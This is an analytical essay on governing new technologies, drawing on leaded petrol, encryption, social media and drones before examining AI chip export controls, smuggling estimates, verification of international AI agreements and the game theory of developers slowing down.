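*Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (2010) argues that the dilemma rests on assumptions about time, knowledge and power that don't always hold. Croy objects that prediction comes in degrees. An engineer in 1990 couldn't foresee everything about electric cars, but she could foresee far more about them than anyone in 1908 could about cars.

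*Social Control of Technological Risks* adds that new technologies often do harm in familiar ways. A new kind of engine, for example, still burns a known fuel and emits known gases. The paper also finds that late control is often good enough. Industrial countries put millions of dirty cars on the road and then cleaned them up, and flying has become extremely safe. But late control works only if the damage done before it takes effect isn't sudden or irreversible.

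Collingridge thought some control was possible. He advised people to prefer technologies whose mistakes they could discover quickly and correct cheaply, and to be wary of huge projects that take years to build and need specialised infrastructure. Croy replies that this flexibility costs money, and that nobody can decide how much to spend on it without some idea of how bad the mistakes will be.

### How a technology becomes entrenched

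Entrenchment is the process by which a technology in use becomes hard to change or remove. It has several causes, which often reinforce each other.

Money already spent changes which option is cheaper. Suppose a dirty fuel additive costs 1 cent a litre to make, plus 1.5 cents to pay for the plant. A clean one costs 1.2 cents, plus 1.2 cents for its plant. Before anyone builds a plant, the clean additive is cheaper, at 2.4 cents against 2.5. Once the dirty plant exists, its owner can keep making the dirty additive for 1 cent or switch to the clean one for 2.4 cents, and so keeps the dirty plant running.

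Users also come to depend on the technology. They buy equipment that works with it, form habits around it and drop the alternatives. A driver whose engine needs a particular fuel can't easily switch to another until she replaces the car.

The people who profit from a technology have more reason to organise than the people it harms. If each year a product earns three companies a total of $500 million and costs 200 million people $5 each, the public loses twice as much as the companies gain. But hardly anyone will go to a hearing over $5, while each company has about $167 million a year at stake.

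Some technologies are hard to govern because they are easy to copy. A carmaker can recall a faulty model because it knows roughly who bought one, but nobody knows where all the copies of a popular program are, and anyone who has kept one can make more.

Finally, regulation takes time. Regulators have to find out what companies are doing, obtain legal powers, write a rule and defend it in court, and the product changes while they do this. The companies also usually hold the best data.

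### Leaded petrol

In the early 1920s General Motors wanted to build more powerful engines, but petrol ignited too early in them and caused knocking. Thomas Midgley, a General Motors chemist, found that tetraethyl lead solved the problem. General Motors, DuPont and Standard Oil set up the Ethyl Corporation to make it, and kept the word "lead" out of the name and the advertising.

The harm from leaded petrol was foreseeable, since doctors had known for centuries that lead was poisonous. According to Needleman and Gee's *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, a chemistry professor warned the US Public Health Service in 1922 that lead dust would collect in busy streets. When the Surgeon General asked about the danger, Midgley replied that the company had given it serious thought, although it had no experimental data. In October 1924, five workers at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey died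 after hallucinations and fits of paranoia, and New York banned the fuel.

At a conference the Surgeon General called in Washington in May 1925, several doctors proposed keeping leaded petrol off the market until someone had shown it was safe. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, predicted that the poisoning would develop so gradually that almost everyone would be using the fuel before the public noticed. Ethyl's president, Frank Howard, answered that the additive was an "apparent gift of God" and asked whether the country should give it up because some laboratory animals had died.

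Ethyl suspended sales while a committee of scientists investigated. The committee had seven months and studied 252 workers. It found no good grounds for a ban, but warned that wider use or longer exposure might change that conclusion and urged the government to keep studying the question. The government never did, and for the next forty years Ethyl and General Motors paid for all the research on the additive.

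Alcohol was an alternative to lead. In 1921 Midgley drove a car to an engineers' meeting on petrol containing 30% alcohol, and praised its clean burning. Once the company had invested in lead, he and his boss denied that any alternative existed. Needleman and Gee call alcohol equally effective, but it cost more. Midgley himself put the cost of making it from farm waste at $2 a gallon. Schwartz, Pitcher and colleagues (1985) found in *Costs and Benefits of Reducing Lead in Gasoline* that even in the 1980s, every other way of raising octane (a fuel's resistance to knocking) cost refiners more at the margin than lead.

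By the mid-1930s at least 70% of American petrol contained lead. The leading expert was Robert Kehoe, whose laboratory depended on the industry. He found lead in Mexican farmers and in workers who didn't handle the additive, and concluded that lead was natural and harmless at those levels. Genus and Stirling report that Collingridge gave the name "Kehoe problem" to cases in which a few experts dominate a field and official limits are based on their errors.

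An outsider, the geochemist Clair Patterson, exposed the mistake. While measuring the age of the Earth, he kept finding lead contamination in his samples. In 1965 he argued that modern people carried hundreds of times more lead than their ancestors had. Kehoe's farmers had been contaminated too. Patterson then lost research contracts with the Public Health Service and the oil industry.

The industry's position finally gave way because General Motors no longer benefited from leaded gasoline. The company had sold its share of Ethyl in 1962, and by 1970 it was planning to meet a new clean-air law with catalytic converters, which lead ruins. In 1973 the new US Environmental Protection Agency also ordered a gradual reduction in lead on health grounds. Ethyl and DuPont sued and won at first, but lost on appeal in 1976.

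Public money for independent research had become available again around 1970. Herbert Needleman used some of it to show that children with more lead in their teeth had lower IQs. The industry attacked him personally, so he was a party to the dispute he later wrote about with Gee. Under the new rules, lead use in American petrol fell by half between 1976 and 1980, and the average American's blood lead fell by 37%.

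In 1985 the US Environmental Protection Agency cut the limit on lead in petrol from 1.10 grams a gallon to 0.10 within a year. Schwartz and colleagues were confident that refiners could meet the new limit with their existing equipment. Refiners could also trade unused lead allowances. According to *The Market-based Lead Phasedown* (Newell and Rogers, 2003), trading saved hundreds of millions of dollars compared with similar rules without it, although it probably led to more violations. *Leading the Charge* describes how refiners that had already paid for equipment to make unleaded petrol stopped supporting deregulation, because weaker rules would have helped their competitors. Once enough companies have spent money on complying with a rule, their investment can therefore help keep it in place.

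The United States banned the last leaded petrol for road vehicles in 1996, by which time children's blood lead levels had fallen by 70% (EPA, 1996). Small aircraft could still use it. Elsewhere the phase-out took much longer, and 117 countries still sold leaded petrol in 2002. A partnership led by the UN's environment programme helped them upgrade refineries, test people's blood and overcome resistance from local fuel dealers (UNEP, *Era of leaded petrol over*, 2021). Algeria was the last country to stop, in July 2021.

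UNEP says that ending leaded petrol prevents more than 1.2 million early deaths a year and saves $2.45 trillion. The savings figure comes from a single 2010 study, according to Dawn's *Leaded petrol runs out of gas, century after first warnings*, and equals nearly 4% of the world economy at that time, so it is best read as a rough guide. Even a tenth of it would far exceed the cost of cleaner refining. Most of the harm from acting late was to people's health, over half a century.

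Leaded petrol fits only half of Collingridge's dilemma, because scientists foresaw the harm when stopping would have been easy. But they had to prove it, and the companies controlled the research. People even forgot some of what they had known. *Ethyl lead gas history* notes that American historians long treated the invention as a heroic episode.

### Strong encryption

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. For most of the twentieth century, governments had nearly all the expertise. That changed in 1976 and 1977, when American academics published methods that let strangers communicate secretly without first meeting to exchange a key.

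The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications for the United States, tried to act early on cryptography. Its director, Bobby Inman, warned in 1979 that open research in the field could damage national security, and he wanted researchers to show the agency their papers before publishing them. In 1981 a committee of academics agreed only to a voluntary system. By then the most important ideas were already in print, and banning American research papers would have raised serious free speech questions.

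In June 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program that let ordinary people strongly encrypt their email. He hurried partly because a Senate bill that year urged companies to make sure the government could read their customers' messages. American law treated strong encryption as a weapon and restricted its export, but copies of PGP spread abroad almost immediately. The customs service investigated Zimmermann for three years and dropped the case in 1996 without charging him.

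The Clinton administration tried a compromise in April 1993. The NSA had designed the Clipper chip to encrypt phone calls strongly, but two government agencies would each hold half of every chip's key. Police with legal authority could combine the halves and listen to calls. Use of the chip was voluntary, so anyone with something to hide could buy another product, and foreign customers did not want the US government to hold their keys. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that users could also defeat the part of the system that gave police access, and within about two years the plan had failed.

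That left the export rules, which generally limited mass-market software to keys of 40 bits. A key of *n* bits has

2ⁿ

possible values, so each extra bit doubles the work of trying them all. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possibilities, and in 1995 a French student broke one in eight days with borrowed computers. A 128-bit key takes 2⁸⁸, or about 3 × 10²⁶, times as much work. No plausible increase in computing power could make up for that, so a government that let such software spread could not expect to break it by brute force later.

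By the late 1990s online shops needed strong encryption to protect credit card numbers. Foreign companies were selling it, and American software firms were complaining about lost sales. In January 2000 the United States allowed companies to export retail encryption products with keys of any length after a single review. The earlier export limits had probably slowed the spread of strong encryption by some years, since many companies sold weaker versions abroad, but they had not stopped anyone determined to have it.

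Many people think this was the right outcome, because anyone who stole or discovered the police's way in could use it too. In 2024 American officials revealed that Chinese hackers had broken into telephone companies and, in some cases, reached the systems used for court-ordered wiretaps. The officials then advised people to use encrypted messaging. Police forces point out that the same encryption also hides terrorists and people who abuse children.

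Governments were slow to control leaded petrol, but once refiners stopped adding lead, new cars stopped emitting it. Governments can't withdraw encryption in the same way, because the method is public and the software costs nothing to copy. They can still pressure companies that run services. In February 2025 Apple stopped offering its strongest cloud encryption to new British users after the British government reportedly ordered it to provide access. People in Britain could still get equally strong protection by encrypting their files with free software.

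### Social media

Facebook opened to anyone aged 13 or over in September 2006. Its minimum age came from a 1998 American privacy law, which requires companies to get a parent's consent before collecting data from younger children. Edward Markey, who helped write the law in Congress, had wanted to protect children up to 16. Internet businesses objected, and so did civil liberties groups, which feared that teenagers would need their parents' permission to look up sensitive subjects such as birth control.

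The law also gave companies little reason to check users' ages. For general websites, it mostly applied only if they actually knew a user was under 13, so a site could ask for a date of birth and accept whatever the child typed.

American officials had another chance in 2008, when the attorneys general of 49 states persuaded MySpace, then one of the largest social networks, to look for ways to verify users' ages. The expert group that studied the options concluded that none would solve the problem. Age checks were unreliable, raised privacy concerns and wouldn't prevent many of the risks children faced. Facebook grew from about 100 million users in 2008 to a billion in 2012.

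The dilemma's knowledge problem is much more severe for social media than it was for leaded petrol. Doctors can measure lead poisoning in blood, whereas the effects of social media depend on what a child sees, who her friends are and what she would otherwise be doing. In 2019 the psychologists Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski found that digital technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in teenagers' well-being. Critics answered that averages across all kinds of screen use can hide serious harm to some children. As with lead, a company also had evidence that outsiders lacked. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, leaked internal research in which some teenage girls said Instagram made them feel worse about their bodies.

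Australia finally acted without waiting for researchers to agree. Since 10 December 2025, large platforms, including Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube, have had to take reasonable steps to stop people under 16 from having accounts. Companies that don't can be fined up to A$49.5 million, but children and parents face no penalty.

In January 2026 the Australian regulator reported that platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts, including nearly 550,000 by Meta. This shows that companies could find many young users once they had a reason to look. But Australia has only around two million children aged 10 to 15, so many of the accounts must have been duplicates or out of use. The regulator also acknowledged that some children still had accounts. Counting closed accounts can't show how many children moved to other apps or used a parent's login, or whether any sleep better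 or feel happier.

An age limit on social media was harder to introduce once teenagers depended on it than it would have been in 2006. A teenager who leaves alone loses touch with friends who stay. A national limit avoids some of that problem by removing everyone under the age at once, which is one of the better arguments for it over leaving the decision to each family. Some isolated teenagers will still lose a community they can't replace nearby.

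### Armed drones

In 1987 seven rich democracies agreed to restrict exports of missiles that could deliver nuclear weapons. Their agreement, the Missile Technology Control Regime, also covers drones. Members are supposed to refuse almost all sales of missiles or drones that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. After the United States began using armed drones in 2001, it applied these limits strictly, and for years it allowed only Britain to buy armed Reaper drones.

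This might have worked if the members had been the only suppliers. But China, which is not a member, was willing to sell armed drones to countries that the United States had turned away, such as Jordan. The political scientist Michael Horowitz and colleagues counted 18 countries that acquired armed drones between 2011 and 2019, and most of them bought from China.

Turkey is a member of the regime, but it built its own armed drones after failing to get American ones. The Bayraktar TB2 carries only about 150 kilograms, well below the regime's strictest limit, and more than 30 countries have ordered it. Canada stopped supplying the drone's camera system after Azerbaijan used TB2s in its 2020 war with Armenia, and the manufacturer switched to a Turkish one.

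In 2016 the United States proposed common standards for exporting armed drones, and about fifty countries signed a short, non-binding declaration. China and Israel, two of the most important exporters, didn't sign. By 2020 the United States was more worried about losing customers to China than about spreading the technology, and it loosened its interpretation of the Missile Technology Control Regime, which also covers drones.

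An agreement on large drones would have had a better chance ten years earlier, when there were fewer suppliers and the United States and Israel had a clear lead. But the leading countries saw little reason to limit themselves then, and China would still have had strong reasons to build its own. An earlier agreement might have slowed the spread of large drones or attached conditions to their use, but it is much less likely that it would have prevented their spread.

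The war in Ukraine made export controls written for missiles look outdated. Both sides fit explosives to small drones that cost a few hundred dollars and contain motors, cameras and radios made for hobbyists. Ukraine said it built more than two million drones in 2024. Extending missile controls to these parts would also restrict toys and farm equipment. China makes so many of the parts that its own export restrictions, which it has tightened since 2023, can still raise prices and cause delays. Governments have also been trying to agree in Geneva on how armies use such weapons, but progress has been slow.

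### The mechanisms already at work in AI

Companies are already investing heavily in AI. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent roughly $400 billion on capital projects in 2025, much of it on data centres, up from about $150 billion in 2023. Collingridge described a "hedging circle" in the energy industry, in which companies build capacity for the demand they expect and customers then find ways to use it. Something similar could easily happen with AI, because the owner of a half-empty data centre has a strong incentive to cut prices and look for new uses.

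AI hardware ages much faster than a refinery. Companies typically write off their servers over about six years or less, so they must keep deciding whether to replace them. The buildings, power connections and debts last longer.

People have taken up AI faster than they took up social media. Conversational AI passed a billion weekly users less than four years after OpenAI released ChatGPT, while Facebook needed more than eight years to reach a billion monthly users. Some users already depend on particular models. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, so many users protested that it brought the model back for paying customers within days. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, despite more protests. A company can still withdraw a model that people are attached to, at least when it has a better one.

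Organisations seem less dependent on AI so far. In a 2025 survey by the consultancy McKinsey, 88% of respondents said their organisation regularly used AI for at least one function, but nearly two-thirds said it hadn't begun to spread AI across the whole business. Unlike a firm that uses a chatbot to draft emails, a hospital that had reorganised its staff around AI could not stop using it immediately.

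The industry has also begun to organise politically. In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch Leading the Future, a group with more than $100 million to spend on candidates who favour light regulation. But Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to a group that supports stronger safeguards. General Motors turned against leaded petrol when its interests changed, and AI companies that have paid for expensive safety measures may likewise prefer rules that require their rivals to do the same.

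Copying makes only some AI models hard to govern. If a model runs only on its developer's servers, even a late ban could work, as the ban on leaded petrol did. Open-weight models can spread by copying, as PGP did, so governments would have to rely on controlling what people do with them.

Regulators are also behind. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, before most people had heard of large language models, and lawmakers had to add rules for general-purpose models during negotiations. The Commission couldn't enforce those rules until more than five years after its proposal. *Social Control of Technological Risks* lists AI among the hardest technologies to regulate because the name covers so many different things. A rule for "AI" can easily burden a harmless spam filter while missing a dangerous system that lawmakers hadn't imagined.

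The resemblance to Kehoe's laboratory is harder to dismiss, because frontier developers still choose which test results outsiders see. Although they publish much more than Ethyl did, a government that wanted to know how dangerous an unreleased model was would still have to start by asking its developer.

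## Can states control the chips and models?

AI chips are easier for governments to control than ideas or software because they are physical goods, use a lot of electricity, and nearly all come from the same few factories. A government can count the chips used to train a model even if it can't inspect the model before its release.

### From the lithography machine to the data centre

The best machines that ASML sells to TSMC use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light to print features smaller than a virus onto silicon. TSMC uses these machines to make processors. It joins each processor in one package with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which supplies data fast enough that the processor doesn't sit idle. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make this memory.

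High-bandwidth memory (HBM) was perhaps the tightest constraint on AI chip production in late 2025, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). It also found that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used more than 90% of the world's HBM and advanced packaging that year.

Different governments can stop different steps. The earlier the step, the longer a refusal takes to have an effect.

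| Step | Main suppliers | Governments that can refuse | How soon the buyer would notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | ASML | Netherlands, United States | After years, because installed machines keep working |
| Other chipmaking tools and chemicals | Japanese, American and Dutch companies | Japan, United States, Netherlands | Months for chemicals, years for machines |
| HBM | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States | When stockpiles run out |
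| Manufacture and packaging | TSMC | Taiwan, United States | Within months |
| Finished chips | Nvidia, AMD | United States | At once, though old chips keep working |
| Rented computing | Cloud companies | United States, the host country | At once |

Old chips stay useful for some time. By Epoch AI's count, the median time from a leading chip's release to the publication of the last frontier model trained on it was 3.9 years.

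The United States appears in every row because a machine made abroad with American technology can need an American export licence. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which licenses exports, extended this requirement to more chipmaking equipment in December 2024 with *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024). The rule exempted the Netherlands and Japan, which had controls of their own, but not South Korea or Taiwan.

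The Netherlands has kept ASML from shipping EUV machines to China since 2019, and in 2023 it began to require export licences for the more advanced machines of the previous generation. Japan began to require export licences for 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment the same year. Taiwan added Huawei and SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, to its restricted list in June 2025. South Korea hosts two of the three HBM makers but has largely left the restrictions to the United States.

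These countries have less independent leverage than their market shares suggest. Washington pressed for most of these controls and could have imposed some itself, because EUV machines contain an American light source. Taiwan, Japan and South Korea also depend on the United States for defence, so they are very unlikely to stop supplying American companies.

China can retaliate too. In autumn 2025 the Dutch government took control of major decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned maker of simple chips. China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese plants, European carmakers began to run short of chips, and the Dutch suspended their order within two months. The smaller chip states would probably find it easier to attach conditions that Washington would welcome, such as a register of every AI chip that leaves a factory.

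### What the export controls have changed

In October 2022 the United States stopped sales of the most advanced AI chips to China. Nvidia designed slightly weaker chips for Chinese customers, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) tightened the rules a year later. Nvidia then designed the H20 under the new rules. The US government restricted high-bandwidth memory in December 2024 and the H20 in April 2025, but reversed the H20 decision that July.

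President Trump went further in December 2025 and said Nvidia could sell China the H200, a much better chip. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced near-automatic refusal with case-by-case review. An exporter has to show that American customers won't wait longer for their chips, that China will get no more than half as many as American customers do, and that an independent American laboratory has tested samples from each shipment.

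In the six months to May 2026, the Commerce Department approved 879,000 of the 3.4 million chips that companies asked to ship, according to Reuters' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). An H200 does about as much arithmetic as an H100, so these licences alone covered roughly as much computing power as all the chips that Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, will probably make in 2026.

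Far fewer may have reached Chinese data centres. About 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong pending Beijing's permission to enter the mainland, and several large internet companies had received only about 10,000 each, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). On 17 November Nvidia said, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping them. It had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the previous quarter. Jensen Huang, the loudest advocate of selling to China, had left as chief executive the week before, as The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* noted.

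Chinese companies could still rent the chips they weren't allowed to buy, for example in Malaysia. A rule that took effect on 19 November requires a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that gives companies from China and certain other countries more than a set amount of computing power. The limit equals about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At 40% of their top speed, that many chips would take about 13 months to reach 10^25 FLOP, the level at which the EU's extra obligations begin.

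Exporters now have to find out who a data centre's customers are. If the data centre won't tell them, the law presumes the exporters knew, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Most shipments to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need a licence. The Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) reports that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions. A Chinese company might still rent a little computing power from each of many unconnected data centres, which would be enough to run models for customers but would work badly for a large training run.

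The same rule abolished an American export control on model weights, which the Biden administration wrote in January 2025 and nobody ever enforced. American export policy now concentrates on hardware.

### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s into China by the end of 2025. The middle estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of all AI compute in China, but only about 3% of the world's.

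Epoch AI used two methods to estimate how many chips had been smuggled into China. It added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists say left legal supply chains, then adjusted for false allegations and undiscovered cases, and got about 530,000. It also multiplied the likely number of dealers in China by how many chips each might sell, and got about 700,000.

Nobody knows what share of smuggled chips investigators find. Epoch AI assumed about a quarter, based partly on research on tax evasion. If the equivalent of 150,000 H100s actually reached China in the known cases, the total would be 600,000 at a detection rate of 25%, but under 190,000 at a rate of 80%.

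Other evidence points to large-scale smuggling. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that about 140,000 chips entered China illegally in 2024, though the number could be as low as 10,000 or as high as several hundred thousand (CNAS, 2025). According to Epoch AI, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia over 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

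### What Huawei can make

SMIC makes Huawei's processors with older lithography machines because it can't buy ASML's best. In *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?*, Epoch AI (2026) expects Huawei to produce about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, nearly twice as many as in 2025, and Nvidia to produce about 5.9 million, each several times as powerful. Huawei's chips would together provide less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia's. Huawei's best chip does about half as much arithmetic per second as Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022.

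Even this output depends on foreign parts. Chinese companies stockpiled more than ten million units of HBM before the December 2024 controls took effect, and Epoch AI expects the stock to run out in 2026. Only about 240,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips will use Chinese HBM, and half of the total will use slower memory. If Huawei had only Chinese HBM, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

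Huawei also has worse software. When DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they couldn't complete a training run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. Huawei partly compensates by connecting thousands of its chips into one system. But its large data centre in Inner Mongolia has only 7% of the computing capacity of xAI's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

But a country doesn't have to match Nvidia's output to train one dangerous model. On paper, Huawei's 2026 chips are equivalent to about 880,000 H100s. A tenth of them, running at 40% of top speed, could reach 10^26 FLOP in about a month. The run would probably take longer with Huawei's software, but it would still be feasible. A chip shortage limits how many models Chinese companies can train, how many experiments they can run and how many customers they can serve, but it can't guarantee that they won't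 build a particular model.

### Time gained and substitutes created

Huawei's chips are about four years behind Nvidia's, but Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of only seven months since 2023. Chinese developers have used Nvidia chips that they bought legally, rented or got from smugglers. AI also advances so quickly that even a large shortage of compute delays a developer by a fairly short time.

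Suppose the leading country has *k* times as much compute for its largest training runs as a rival, and both know the same methods. Suppose also that effective compute, which counts both extra hardware and better methods, grows by a factor of *g* each year. The rival then trails by

ln k / ln g

years. If training runs grow fourfold a year and better methods make each operation three times as useful, *g* is 12. A fivefold disadvantage in compute, roughly China's according to the UN panel's figures, then costs about eight months. A 25-fold disadvantage would cost only about 16 months.

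The first result is so close to the measured gap partly by luck. Companies keep some methods secret and don't use all of a country's chips for one run. But the formula shows why a government has to restrict a rival's compute very severely to gain much time. To gain one year, it would need twelve times as much compute as its rival.

Supporters of the controls think even this is worth having. McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, argues that Huawei can't catch Nvidia and that the United States should keep its controls. The Institute for Progress, another Washington think tank, adds that Beijing will create demand for Chinese chips whatever the United States does, so selling American ones would do little to hold Huawei back. Beijing's reluctance to let in the licensed H200s supports this.

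Critics say the controls gave Chinese chipmakers a protected market. On paper, Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the leading source of AI computing power in China, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. The more Chinese developers use Huawei's chips, the more faults they find for Huawei to fix. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* reports that officials in Washington came to share this worry and eventually seem to have concluded that H200 sales could slow China's push for independence. Bloomberg's *Nvidia gets US licence for small amount of H200 chip exports* reports that Nvidia executives have also warned that Chinese chipmakers could disrupt the industry, although Nvidia wanted to sell in China.

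The controls have had other drawbacks. China cut off exports of rare-earth minerals and magnets, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the United States had to resume Nvidia's sales to get them back, according to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*. Chinese developers also learned to get more work out of each chip.

The controls have probably hurt China more so far than they have helped Huawei. China was subsidising its chip industry years before 2022, so it would have tried to build substitutes anyway. As long as the supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) limits how many chips Huawei can make, extra customers don't help it much. That could change around 2028, when Epoch AI expects Chinese memory to be much more plentiful. The case for controls on chipmaking machines and memory is stronger than the case for the ban on finished chips, because China has no good substitute for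 the machines or the memory yet.

### Published weights and cheaper training

Chip controls do almost nothing to restrict a model that has already been published, because running one copy of even a large open-weight model takes only a server or two. Recent estimates put the best open-weight models about three to seven months behind the best closed ones, depending on the measure. Epoch AI's estimate from late 2025 was near the lower end.

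If companies put a safeguard only in closed models, people can therefore expect an equally capable model that lacks it within months. The averages come from general tests, so the delay for a particular dangerous skill could be longer or shorter. A government can forbid its own companies to publish weights, but an American ban would leave many of the strongest open-weight models available because they are Chinese. A joint ban by the United States and China would cover most of the frontier, though it couldn't recall weights already published.

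Training a model to a given level of performance also takes less compute over time. In 2024 researchers at Epoch AI and elsewhere estimated that the compute needed had been halving about every eight months, a nearly threefold improvement each year. Some later estimates put the rate of improvement much higher.

Suppose training a model with some dangerous capability takes 10^26 FLOP today, and the law forbids runs above 10^24. Developers would need a hundredfold improvement to get under the cap. If efficiency improves by a factor of *g* each year, that takes

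ln 100 / ln g

years. At threefold yearly gains it takes about 4.2 years, at sixfold 2.6 years and at sixteenfold 1.7 years. A government could lower the cap as methods improved, but it would then forbid more and more harmless work and would have to watch much smaller groups of chips.

A cap might slow these gains if it also covered research. Developers find better methods largely by trying many ideas, and some improvements appear only at large scale. Epoch AI has estimated that OpenAI used most of its research compute in 2024 on experiments and other work rather than on the final training runs of models it released. If a limit on research compute cut yearly gains from threefold to 1.5-fold, the hundredfold improvement would take more than eleven years.

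Nobody knows whether a cap would slow research that much. Developers' existing ideas would keep spreading, and scarcity can make researchers more inventive, as it seems to have done in China.

### How governments could check an agreement

If governments agreed on limits, each would want proof that the others were keeping them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) describes six layers of checks for AI work that uses thousands of advanced chips. One is inside the chip, two use separate devices attached to the hardware, and three rely on people. The layers overlap, so a state would have to defeat several of them to cheat. Baker and colleagues think states could eventually verify compliance this way, but nobody has yet built or thoroughly tested many of the devices.

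Governments could start a chip register now. Factories would report the serial number of every AI chip, owners would report each sale or move, and inspectors would count the chips in data centres. Counting can reveal that chips are unaccounted for. For example, the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, according to Bloomberg reporting cited by Epoch AI. The company is suspected of diverting chips to China, but no court has established where the rest went. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use.

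A register would have to start with a count of existing AI chips, because the five largest designers had already shipped about 20 million by late 2025. It would also need China to report what SMIC makes.

Satellite pictures and electricity records can reveal large undeclared data centres. A developer needs about 29,000 H100s running at 40% of top speed to finish a training run of 10^26 FLOP in 100 days. At roughly 1,000 watts each, those chips would draw 29 megawatts before cooling, which is hard to hide. A run of 10^24 FLOP over the same period needs only about 290 chips and 0.3 megawatts, roughly what a large supermarket uses, so inspectors could easily miss it.

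They would also have to know what declared chips were doing. Training a large model makes thousands of chips exchange data constantly, so a device monitoring the network cables could help distinguish training from answering customers' questions. Power sensors could estimate how hard the chips were working without relying on the owner's software.

Inspectors could then test whether the owner had described the work honestly. The owner would keep records of each stage of a computation, and inspectors would pick some stages at random, run them again on a machine both sides trusted and compare the results. If the owner had falsified a fraction *f* of the stages and inspectors checked *n* of them, the chance of catching at least one would be

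1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 5% of the stages are false and inspectors check 60, they have about a 95% chance of finding at least one false stage. The test can detect false records, but inspectors would need the register and the power sensors to notice work that the owner never recorded.

This method needs more development. Rounding can make the same calculation give slightly different results on different chips, so engineers have to make it exactly repeatable or agree how much difference to allow. The trusted machine would also have to check the work without revealing the owner's model or data. Nobody has shown that this works in a large data centre owned by a government that is trying to cheat.

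Chips could also provide evidence of their location and use. A chip can prove roughly where it is by answering a coded message from a nearby server. No signal travels faster than light, so if the reply arrives within two milliseconds, the chip is at most 300 kilometres from the server. In late 2025 Nvidia built optional software that estimates a chip's location from such delays. Future chips might also keep signed records of their computations, which inspectors could read.

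Existing chips aren't secure enough for this. A government that owns a chip can take it apart and try to extract the secret key the chip signs with. The government also has to trust that the chip doesn't report more than the government agreed to. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to explain possible back doors in its H20 chip, and Nvidia denied putting any there. Each side would probably insist on examining the design and then checking that the factory had followed it.

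Relying on whistleblowers requires no new technology. A large training run involves many engineers, and any of them might report a violation if the agreement offered money and a safe place to live. But people who work on secret government projects face severe punishment for talking, and no insider exposed the Soviet germ weapons programme for most of two decades.

Governments could therefore check compliance with a limit on very large data centres much sooner than with a limit of 10^24 FLOP on individual training runs. But as training methods improved, inspectors would have to find smaller runs. A hundredfold improvement in efficiency, which could happen within two to four years at the rates above, would cut the chips needed to train a model from 29,000 to 290.

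## Can anyone slow down while rivals continue?

Outsiders can't yet reliably confirm that a developer has stopped training a model. A company or country that slows down therefore has to guess whether its rivals will do the same, and how much it will lose if they don't.

### Two kinds of race

Suppose two companies, A and B, each decide whether to slow down for safety or keep racing. The table gives invented scores for how much they like each outcome, with A's score first.

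| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each company would rather they both slowed down than both raced. But whatever B does, A scores one point more by racing, and the same is true for B. So two sensible companies will both race and get 1 point each. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Promises don't help much, because each company still gains by breaking its promise, so someone has to penalise racing.

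Now suppose racing alone is worth only 2, perhaps because the winner would fear losing control of something it had built in a hurry. A's best choice is now to slow if B slows and race if B races. This is an assurance game. If A thinks B will slow with probability *p*, it should slow when

3p > 2p + (1 − p)

which means *p* > 1/2. No penalty is necessary here. Good enough evidence that B is slowing will do.

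The two companies may disagree about which game they are in. An executive who thinks a rushed system has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe will probably want to win, while one who thinks the chance is 30% may want to slow down if the others do too. Real companies also make this choice repeatedly, so one can slow down for a few weeks and stay slow only if its rivals follow. That makes cooperation easier, as long as the company can see what its rivals are doing.

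### How careful a leader can afford to be

In the table, slowing down is all or nothing. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which teams choose how careful to be.

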